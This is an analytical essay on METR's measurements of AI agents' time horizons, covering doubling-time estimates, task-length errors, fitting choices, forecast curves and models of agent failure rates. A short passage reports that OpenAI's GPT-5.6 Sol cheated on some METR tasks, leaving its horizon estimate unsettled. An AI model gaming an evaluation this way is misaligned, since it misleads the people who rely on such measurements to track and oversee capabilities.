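The long-run doubling time could hardly change, because METR reused the three earliest horizons. In the later windows, the new tasks cut the doubling time by about a fifth. The choice of window matters even more. On suite 1.1 alone, a forecaster can justify annual growth of 3.6 times or 17 times, depending on the start date of the fit.

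The doubling time fell because older models' horizons were shorter on the new suite and newer models' were longer. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. The two models came out 21 months apart. The gap between their horizons was four doublings on the old suite, or one every 5.2 months, and is 5.9 doublings on the new suite, or one every 3.6 months.

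METR also moved its tests to different software, but this explains little of the change. When it ran three models on the new suite using both the old and new software, each model's horizon differed by only a few minutes between the two.

The new doubling time for models since 2023, 131 days, lies inside the old interval, but the two estimates should have been closer. The intervals describe how much the estimate should vary between two separately drawn sets of tasks, and these two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no strict rule for which tasks to include, so there is no single correct doubling time for the suite to estimate.

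### Task lengths that nobody timed

The logistic fit treats each task's length as known, but for 29% of the tasks in suite 1.1, the length is an expert's estimate, used because METR had no valid set of timed attempts. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks that are eight hours or longer.

In METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, the statistician Alex Barry measured the errors in task lengths. He compared different people's times on the same task, and compared experts' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. For tasks with four successful attempts, averaging reduces the error to a factor of about 1.65.

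Random errors of this size would partly cancel if they were spread evenly, but the longest tasks in a noisy list are disproportionately tasks whose lengths were overestimated. A model that solves them gets credit for more hours than it should, so the 50% horizons of the strongest models are probably too long. Older models' horizons are less affected because they depend on shorter tasks.

METR's practice of ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect, making task lengths too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

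That result fits the algebra of the regression line, in which shared errors cancel. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might not cancel. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, it would have understated the lengths of those tasks, and the slope would be wrong. METR's Thomas Kwa relays a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham in a note on the limits of time horizons. Most long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

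Errors in the estimates for long tasks affect a doubling time fitted to a short period more than one fitted to a long period. If those estimates are twice what they should be, the latest models appear one doubling too far ahead. Over the six years from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, removing one of ten doublings would lengthen the doubling time from 7.2 months to 8. A single year at 131 days per doubling contains only 2.8 doublings, so removing one would lengthen the doubling time to 204 days and eliminate the apparent acceleration.

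### Claude Opus 4.6

On February 20, 2026, METR published a central estimate of about 14.5 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the specific number literally. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

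The drop from 14.5 hours to 12 came from fixing a mistake in METR's code, which had subtracted a penalty proportional to *k*² from the quantity it maximised. Such penalties, called regularisation, are used to stop a fit from following noise too closely, but this one made every curve flatter than the data warranted. A very strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so most of the data lie to the left of the point where its curve crosses 50%. A flatter curve through those data crosses 50% further to the right, which makes the horizon longer. For weak models, it crosses further to the left, which makes the horizon shorter.

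METR corrected the code on March 3, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR logged no other change between February 20 and March 3, so the correction appears to account for the whole drop, which equals about a quarter of a doubling, or five weeks of progress.

The mistake had also made the trend slightly too steep, because it raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. METR published its January doubling times before the correction, but the effect on them should be small. Cutting the last horizon by 20% in a series that began in early 2023 lengthens a doubling time of 131 days to about 137.

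Barry went on to test choices that were defensible rather than mistaken, using Opus 4.6 because its horizon was the closest to the end of the suite. Several of his alternatives change the estimate more than the correction did:

| How the horizon is calculated | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
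| Same steepness *k* for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row has the strangest result: giving the model a perfect record on easy tasks lowers its horizon by three hours. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. Because the likelihood heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, the fit flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. The flatter curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to limit how far the crossing moves.

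Using one steepness for all models avoids much of this. To compare methods, Barry held out each family of tasks in turn, refitted the curves without it, and predicted its results. The shared steepness predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, then improved on the method by allowing a nonlinear relation between task length and difficulty. On this evidence, eight hours is a better central estimate for Opus 4.6 than twelve.

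The adjustment for errors in task lengths uses a method called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry added increasing amounts of random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. On average, adding as much error as the data already contain makes the horizon of Opus 4.6 about one and a half times as long. But in individual simulations the effect ranged from no change to more than doubling, so the adjusted horizon is only a rough estimate.

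Leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate mostly because of a few research-engineering problems. Claude Opus 4.6 always solved one that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the model was simply good at optimisation problems. If so, the score is legitimate, but a few problems of one kind account for almost five hours of the estimated horizon.

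Most of Barry's alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but the new estimates generally stay within the published intervals. He considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

### Above 16 hours

To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left METR without a firm upper bound. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether this was an acceleration or a statistical artifact. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

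The suite had been in use for only a few weeks when METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report. METR attached its 16-hour warning on May 8, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the chart until the autumn. A forecaster who took a starting horizon from the chart that summer could say that the best models were probably above some value, but had little basis for saying how far above.

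The November 2026 update extended the range with far longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. Timing people on them would be slow and expensive, but Barry found larger errors in estimated lengths. A horizon near the top of the new range may therefore be no more precise than the 12-hour figure was for Opus 4.6.

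### The dispute over 80% horizons

Forecasts such as *AI 2027* use 80% horizons, which are harder to estimate than 50% ones. Kwa described them as an afterthought in the original paper. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so its upper and lower parts can't vary independently. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall.

Moss's more basic objection, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is that an 80% horizon can mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, while the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly picked task of that length.

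The two definitions differ because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Suppose a third of the one-hour tasks are easy, a third average and a third hard, and a model has an 80% chance of success on an average one. If its log-odds of success are four units higher on the easy tasks and four units lower on the hard ones, its chances on them are 99.5% and 7%. On a one-hour task picked at random, it then succeeds only 62% of the time. This is below 80% because a hard task can lower the chance by up to 80 percentage points, while an easy one can raise it by at most 20. When the chance on an average task is 50%, the gains and losses balance and the two definitions agree.

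Moss estimated the spread in difficulty from METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gave a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, whereas METR had reported around 15. Moss believed that METR was calculating something close to the typical horizon and so overstated what models could reliably do by roughly a factor of ten. The gap between 21.1 and 0.8 minutes is 4.7 doublings. With a constant doubling time of 4.3 months, switching from the typical to the marginal horizon delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

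Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits the curve near one hour, it uses every attempt at every task of about that length, including hard ones, without working out what an average task of that length would be. Kwa also pointed out that errors in the recorded lengths flatten the curve, which makes METR's 80% horizons too short, so correcting for them should raise the figure, whereas Moss's calculation had lowered it. For the latest model in Moss's original analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and five for the marginal.

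Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. But his own model, which also allows for differences in difficulty, gave 80% horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. A two-hour task wrongly recorded as 20 minutes looks like a very hard 20-minute task. Barry had therefore kept the tasks with estimated lengths separate.

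Moss conceded that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal horizon either, since calculating the marginal horizon properly requires averaging over the spread in task difficulty. Moss also accepted that poorly estimated task lengths could explain the short marginal horizons, and said that with the public data the answer would depend mostly on a modeller's prior assumptions.

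Barry later checked this more directly on Opus 4.6. One of his methods, local regression, estimates the success rate at each length from tasks of roughly that length, without assuming a logistic curve or any particular spread in difficulty. The 80% horizon estimated this way is very nearly the marginal horizon by definition. It was about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 from METR's logistic curve. If the marginal horizon were ten times shorter, the model would have failed far more of the tasks between seven minutes and an hour than it did. Other reasonable curves gave 80% horizons up to twice as long as METR's, so METR's figures are uncertain by about a factor of two and are more likely too low than too high.

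## Can the data tell a constant doubling time from a changing one?

A straight line and a gentle curve can fit the same few years of horizons almost equally well, then separate quickly. Suppose progress has followed the decaying-difficulty curve with *r* = 0.9, and the next doubling will take 4.5 months. The horizon would then have doubled 4.8 times over the past 30 months. A straight line joining the first and last points of that period is at most about 0.3 of a doubling above the curve. One year from now, the curve is one doubling above the extended line, and 30 months from now it is 5.6 doublings above, a factor of almost 50.

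A statistical test would probably miss so slight a bend. Take the earlier example of 11 models released three months apart, with a typical scatter of half a doubling, and fit the quadratic curve with its squared term, *At*². For evenly spaced releases, the standard error of *A* is

SE(*A*) = *s* / (*h*² × √[*n*(*n*² − 1)(*n*² − 4)/180])

where *s* is the scatter, *n* is the number of models and *h* is the gap between releases in years. This comes to 0.27, so the 95% interval extends 0.63 on either side of the estimate. The *r* = 0.9 curve has an *A* of only about 0.19 over those 30 months, so the test would usually find no significant curvature even though the curvature is real.

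Doubling the length of the record cuts the standard error to about a fifth. With the same scatter and pace of releases, another 18 months of data would probably be enough to detect the bend. By then, the two forecasts would already differ by two doublings.

### Four curves through METR's results

Jonas Moss ran this kind of comparison on METR's January 2026 suite in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss used item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. If students answer different questions, their raw percentages aren't comparable, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The chance that a student with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

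*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. Moss assumed that average difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, but let individual tasks be easier or harder than their length suggests. The variation was large: a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

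Ability then follows a curve over release dates, though individual models can lie above or below it. Moss tried four curves. The first is a straight line, which means a constant doubling time. The second is quadratic, which lets growth accelerate. The third is a power law, in which ability rises with a power of time, so growth can be faster or slower than exponential. (In the power-law growth described earlier, the horizon, not ability, rises with a power of time.) The fourth is S-shaped and levels off at a maximum ability.

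All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, in a total summed over the whole dataset, and their average squared errors were nearly identical. With the straight line, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The forecasts for the 50% horizon were much further apart:

| Ability over time | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
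|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Switching between the straight line and the quadratic curve moves the forecast date for the one-month threshold by ten months and the date for the 125-year threshold by two and a half years. The S-curve fits the same results but almost never reaches either threshold.

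Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a range of plausible values chosen in advance, and updates it with the data. Moss's estimate of the date hardly moved from its prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. An ordinary curve fit always returns a date, even when the data contains little information about it. titotal's fit put the infinity before 2030, but Moss's result suggests that METR's data can't support a date like that.

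Moss found no support for subexponential growth, because the power-law curve could have bent either way and it bent towards faster growth. The S-curve's good score weakens this as evidence against a later slowdown, since a series can grow exponentially or faster until shortly before it levels off.

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because Moss treated the human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. The priors could matter more. The forecasts depend heavily on them, but AI coding assistants chose them and Moss didn't test alternatives.

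METR's Thomas Kwa objected that the comparison left out the models from before 2023, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full series best. When Moss refitted the curves to all of METR's models, the scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. But the longer series bent visibly just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and none of the smooth curves fit that bend well.

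### What held-out data can test

To calculate these scores, a statistician leaves out one result, fits the model to the others, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the missing result. The statistician repeats this for every result and adds up the logarithms. A curve with too many parameters tends to fit noise and predict the missing results badly, so the score penalizes overfitting.

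But leaving out one of GPT-5's results still leaves all its others. The most useful information for predicting whether GPT-5 will complete a particular two-hour task is how it did on other tasks and how other models did on that one. The curve over release dates adds little, especially since each model's ability can differ from it. Four curves with very different forecasts for 2030 can therefore get almost the same score.

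Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families of tasks, which is a harder test of how well a method predicts success on new tasks. But it can't test a trend, because their models don't use release dates. Their improvement on METR's method is good evidence about the horizons, but not about whether the next doubling will be shorter.

Testing a trend requires fitting the curves to models released before some date and then predicting the results of later ones. Kwa and colleagues did something similar in reverse. They began with nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons on the longer tasks doubled about every six months. The error bars were very wide, and using only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of about three months. They then wrote the suite's very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and see whether the trend extended back to 2019.

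The trend roughly held. With newer models included, the doubling time was 172 days for 2023–2025 and 207 days for the whole period, a difference within the margin of error. Over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, those two rates differ by about one and a half doublings, or less than a factor of three. GPT-2's horizon is uncertain by a factor of six, so the test could rule out a sharp change in the doubling time but not a mild one.

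### METR's case for the exponential

Kwa and colleagues chose the straight line partly because they had only 12 frontier models. The line's two parameters already accounted for at least 96% of the variation, and they thought extra parameters were more likely to fit noise than to improve predictions. They considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. With a small enough growth parameter, this curve is almost a straight line, so it can always match the line's fit, and a slightly better fit wouldn't show that growth was accelerating.

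They argue against a logistic curve because nobody can estimate its ceiling from the early part. On such a curve, the growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − *H*/*γ*), where *H* is the horizon and *γ* is the ceiling. If the ceiling is 20 times the present horizon, growth has slowed by only 5%. METR's doubling time had a margin of error of about 19%, so the data could not distinguish a ceiling 20 times the present horizon from one 1,000 times the horizon. METR also says on its web page that small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings, and that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown.

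These are good reasons not to trust a third parameter estimated from 12 points, but they aren't evidence that it is zero, as a straight-line forecast assumes. Leaving out curvature narrows the forecast interval without making the future any more certain. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may change but prefer to discuss the possible causes qualitatively, partly because more sophisticated models whose forecasts can reach infinity often give very wide intervals.

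### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues fitted logistic curves anyway, using 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released in November 2025. Their single logistic curve had its inflection point in June 2025, already in the past, whereas METR had put any inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues took the June 2025 date as evidence that a plateau is plausible, but it also illustrates METR's point that these estimates are unstable.

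They try to explain why progress looked exponential with a model that multiplies a base contribution by a reasoning contribution. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason step by step, so earlier models determine the base curve, and models from o1-preview (September 2024) onward determine how much reasoning adds. On this account, base models improved quickly while developers could afford to scale them up, then improved more slowly just as reasoning became the main source of progress.

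Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part model with three kinds of curve and compared the average squared error of the resulting horizons with that of two simpler fits:

| Fit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

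The logistic versions have the smallest errors, but the comparison favours them. It measures errors in the horizon itself, not its logarithm, so the longest horizons dominate. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon counts thousands of times as much as a sixfold overestimate of GPT-2's horizon of two or three seconds. Ge and colleagues fitted the single logistic curve by minimizing this same error, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

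The last row shows that the table reveals little about the shape of the curve. The two-part exponential model becomes an ordinary exponential when its reasoning term is close to zero, so it should be able to match METR's line. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to a different target, success and failure on individual tasks. They say that the comparison isn't fair and that all the fits were tested on the same data used to make them.

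The inflection dates are also uncertain. The date for reasoning, June 2026, is more than six months after the last model in the data. The reasoning curve is based on only about half of the 15 models, all released within 14 months.

Later models soon exceeded the single logistic curve's forecast. The curve allowed only one more doubling after June 2025, when the longest measured horizons were under two hours. Ge and colleagues dated their paper February 9, 2026, and that same month METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that, after correction, was about 12 hours. Some of the gap arose because METR changed its task suite, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by about half, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. But by early March, Cotra thought the software forecasts she had made in January were much too conservative.

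The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, so results from earlier AI models could not show which was right. Both forecasts were probably too low by then. Extending the 207-day trend from GPT-5 to July 2026 gives a horizon of seven hours, or 11 hours using GPT-5's figure from the new suite. The best models had apparently passed both figures by May, when they reached the 16-hour limit of METR's suite. This is evidence against an early plateau, but also evidence that the seven-month doubling time was out of date.

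The forecasts diverged just as METR's measurements became unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026, METR couldn't settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

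GPT-5.2 had a horizon of roughly six hours in December 2025. From there, a constant doubling time of 4.3 months gives about 17 hours by late June, and *r* = 0.9 gives about 18. How cheating is scored changes the result by a factor of more than 20, so this model can't help choose between the curves. METR's longer tasks allowed a better test in November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still "improving rapidly". A plateau could have started later than Ge and colleagues estimated, but there was no clear sign of one.

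### A break in 2024

The bend that Moss's smooth curves missed suggests that the doubling time may have been constant until it changed around 2024, and roughly constant since. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 suite, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year now. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months.

Moss wanted to try two straight lines joined near the release of o1, but the calculations took too long. A commenter on the post did fit such a model and found a break in early 2024, months before o1-preview, with ability rising almost eight times as fast afterwards. A blend with 64% of the weight on the broken line and 36% on a single straight line best predicted held-out results. The commenter called this a lean rather than a clear win, since the two models fitted almost equally well.

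An eightfold change is far more than the post's growth rates imply, since going from threefold to tenfold growth a year only doubles the number of doublings per year. The difference is probably due to having so few models before the break that one or two early versions of GPT-4 can determine the earlier slope.

METR's change of task suite may also exaggerate the break. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their old horizons, while the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. If GPT-3.5's horizon would also have fallen on the new suite, keeping the old figure makes progress up to late 2023 look too slow and the later speedup too sharp. The original suite, which doesn't have this problem, also shows faster growth from 2024, though the speedup is smaller.

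The horizon scale is another possible cause. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers human task times from AI results, found that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time across several benchmarks, with horizons doubling about every six months. On METR's tasks, however, Fithian found that difficulty rises little between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Frontier models were passing through that range in 2023 and 2024, so steady progress in ability could have produced a sudden jump in the horizon.

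Nguyen and Fithian also found evidence against this explanation. They estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's method assumes a straight-line relation, so its chart seems to have followed ability through the flat stretch without the jump. A bend in the chart would then also be a bend in measured ability. The choice of tasks could still distort measured ability.

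Kwa and colleagues left a formal test for a break in the trend to future work. They had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. Such a test also has to correct for choosing the break date from the data, because trying every possible date and keeping the best one will often produce what looks like a strong break in random noise.

Even a real break could mean several things for a forecast. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers sped up progress by training models to take long sequences of actions, using rewards for good outcomes. They thought this more likely than not to raise the growth rate, but it could also be a one-time boost that ends once developers have made the easy gains. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when this kind of training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The break would then be a large step spread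 over several years. Growing tenfold a year instead of threefold for two years would add about three and a half doublings.

A horizon of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings above the 12 hours reached in February 2026. If the faster pace is permanent, models reach 167 hours around April 2027. An immediate return to the old pace would delay that to about July 2028. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, starting from 3.6 months, they get there around February 2027. The forecasts for a permanently faster pace and for shrinking doubling times differ by only two months, and Opus 4.6's horizon is far too uncertain to detect a difference that small.

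A second break may already have happened. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Two breaks in the same direction within two years would look much like a curve, and a forecaster who fits a new straight line after each break will keep predicting dates that are too late.

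## Why might each doubling become easier or harder?

Because the measurements can't show whether the doubling time is changing, forecasters choose the difficulty factor *r* mostly by argument. Their choice greatly affects the forecast. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, raising *r* from its default of 0.92 to 1 in the AI Futures Project's newer model moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. The arguments concern why AI agents fail more often at longer tasks, and whether that changes as the tasks get longer still.

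### A steady rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest explanation. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. A long task is then a chain of short ones, and the agent has to get through them all. If *L* is the task's length and *H* is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

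*p* = 2^(−*L*/*H*)

An agent's time horizon works like a half-life. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes one day, it has a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

If the agent fails at a rate of *λ* per hour, its horizon is

*H* = ln 2/*λ*

If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, halving that chance doubles its horizon. An agent with a 1% chance of failing each minute has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes, and one with a 0.5% chance has a 50% horizon of 138 minutes. The horizons at 80% and 99% success double too, which would explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80%.

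Under this model, *r* depends on how hard it is to halve the failure rate again. If developers cut the rate by a fixed percentage each month, the horizon grows exponentially. If they cut it by a fixed amount each month, the rate reaches zero on a specific date and the horizon follows a hyperbola with an *r* of 0.5. That curve fits METR's data badly. If the remaining failures are harder to eliminate than earlier ones, *r* can be above 1. A constant failure rate within tasks is compatible with all three patterns.

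### What error recovery does to the curve

Ord took the model's good fit as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent makes *m* serious mistakes per hour and repairs a share *c* of them. Only the unrepaired mistakes cause failure, so

*H* = ln 2/[*m*(1 − *c*)]

Raising the share of repaired mistakes from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. If the share rises steadily, each doubling comes sooner than the last. But it may not rise steadily, since the last few mistakes are probably the hardest to notice.

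Recovery can also change the shape of the curve. An agent might fail mostly at the start of a task, and be able to repair almost anything once it has a sound plan and good tests. Suppose its failure rate starts at 0.5 per hour and shrinks by 63% every three hours. Its 50% horizon is then 1.9 hours. Halving the starting rate to 0.25 raises the horizon to 7.7 hours, which is two doublings instead of the one that a constant failure rate would give. With a starting rate of 0.2, the chance of success never drops below about 55%, however long the task, so the 50% horizon is infinite, though the 80% horizon is only 1.4 hours. An agent that sometimes fails can therefore have an infinite 50% horizon if its failure rate falls fast enough as the task goes on.

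### Whether agents fail less as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's results with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

*p* = 2^(−(*L*/*H*)^*κ*)

A *κ* of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard rate, and a lower value means the rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *κ* below 1, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Most AI agents had a *κ* of about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, those values give success rates of 6% for the AI and 20% for the human, while a constant hazard rate gives 0.1%.

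At a *κ* of 0.6, each halving of the failure rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.2 instead of 2. That factor is the same for every halving, so a low *κ* doesn't by itself make later doublings easier. Growth would speed up if *κ* fell from one generation of models to the next, but Ord saw little change in *κ* over the years.

The curve's shape may come from differences between tasks rather than from what happens within each one. If the failure rate is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others, nearly all the successes on long tasks come from those with low failure rates. The average success rate then falls more slowly with task length than it would if all tasks were alike, which looks like a failure rate that declines during each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a success curve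 of METR's usual steepness is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information about whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Two attempts at a one-hour task expose the agent to two hours of risk. If its failure rate is constant, it is as likely to succeed at both attempts as to complete one two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is more likely to complete the two-hour task, so a single task as hard as the two attempts together must be longer than two hours. If the rate rises, that task is shorter than two hours.

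Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell, so the data don't show the kind of recovery that would make the horizon infinite. On the original suite, comparing attempts made at different times pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. On the newer suite, three of the five leading models that could be compared this way showed a rising rate. None of ten models showed a rising rate when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The test assumes that attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could mean that errors compound, or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human working time.

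Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, offers an explanation in which recovery hardly matters. A longer task is more likely to contain one very hard step, and that step decides the result. Treat a task as *n*ₜ random draws from some range of difficulties, and a model's ability as *n*ₘ draws from the same range. The model succeeds if the highest draw is one of its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so

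*p* = *n*ₘ/(*n*ₘ + *n*ₜ) = 1/(1 + *n*ₜ/*n*ₘ)

If the number of steps is proportional to the task's length, this explanation gives METR's logistic curve with a steepness of 1. It also fits the finding that GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt. An agent that can't do a step at all gains little from being good at fixing slips, and this explanation gives no reason for later doublings to be easier.

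### Software that is easy to check

An agent can fix only the mistakes it notices. Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. But agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback.

Some software tasks give plenty of feedback. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from an AI safety organisation, describes how an agent can write a set of tests and then keep improving its program until it passes. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. The post estimates that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years as of March 2026, provided that they don't require new ideas. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, whereas the author had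 expected it to be four times.

The estimate draws partly on the author's trials. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of it. The code was poor, and the agents tended to stop too early. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days to slightly over a week of progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas.

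Redwood Research concludes that horizons on easily checked software are already growing much faster than exponentially, because an agent that keeps catching its mistakes can keep going. Its forecast for the end of 2026 has the flat curve that good recovery would produce, with a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of hours or days. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of two years would imply a 90% horizon of about 15 weeks. However, differences between tasks could also produce the flat curve, and Redwood attributes most of the failures to them. The post also has no series of measured horizons from which to calculate successive doubling times. It is therefore better evidence that checking greatly extends the horizon than that *r* is below 1.

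### Does AI need an infinite horizon?

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Eli Lifland argue for faster growth without relying on past data. They expect that an AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length. It will then succeed at almost any task, however long, so its horizon will be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon must grow faster than exponentially before that AI arrives. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives superexponential growth a 90% probability, twice as high as in the 2025 forecast. He expects the change to be gradual because a sudden jump from exponential growth to infinity would be strange.

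The 2025 forecast itself contains an objection, which titotal quotes. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than people. As long as its success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its horizon may stay finite. According to Ord, the people METR tested succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and slightly more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. By METR's definition, they had a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, and so would an AI that matched them at every length.

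Lifland prefers to define a task's length as the time a suitable worker would need, assuming that the worker eventually finishes, and to require that the AI complete the task at least as efficiently. Under this definition, an AI that beats people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. But METR's chart doesn't measure this kind of horizon, so the argument doesn't show that the line on the chart must bend upwards.

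Kokotajlo has also described a toy model, discussed in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. What a worker achieves rises in a straight line with time. The AI's line starts higher, because it is better at quick tasks, but the human's line is steeper. The horizon is the time at which the human catches up:

*t* = (*a*₀ − *h*₀)/(*h* − *a*)

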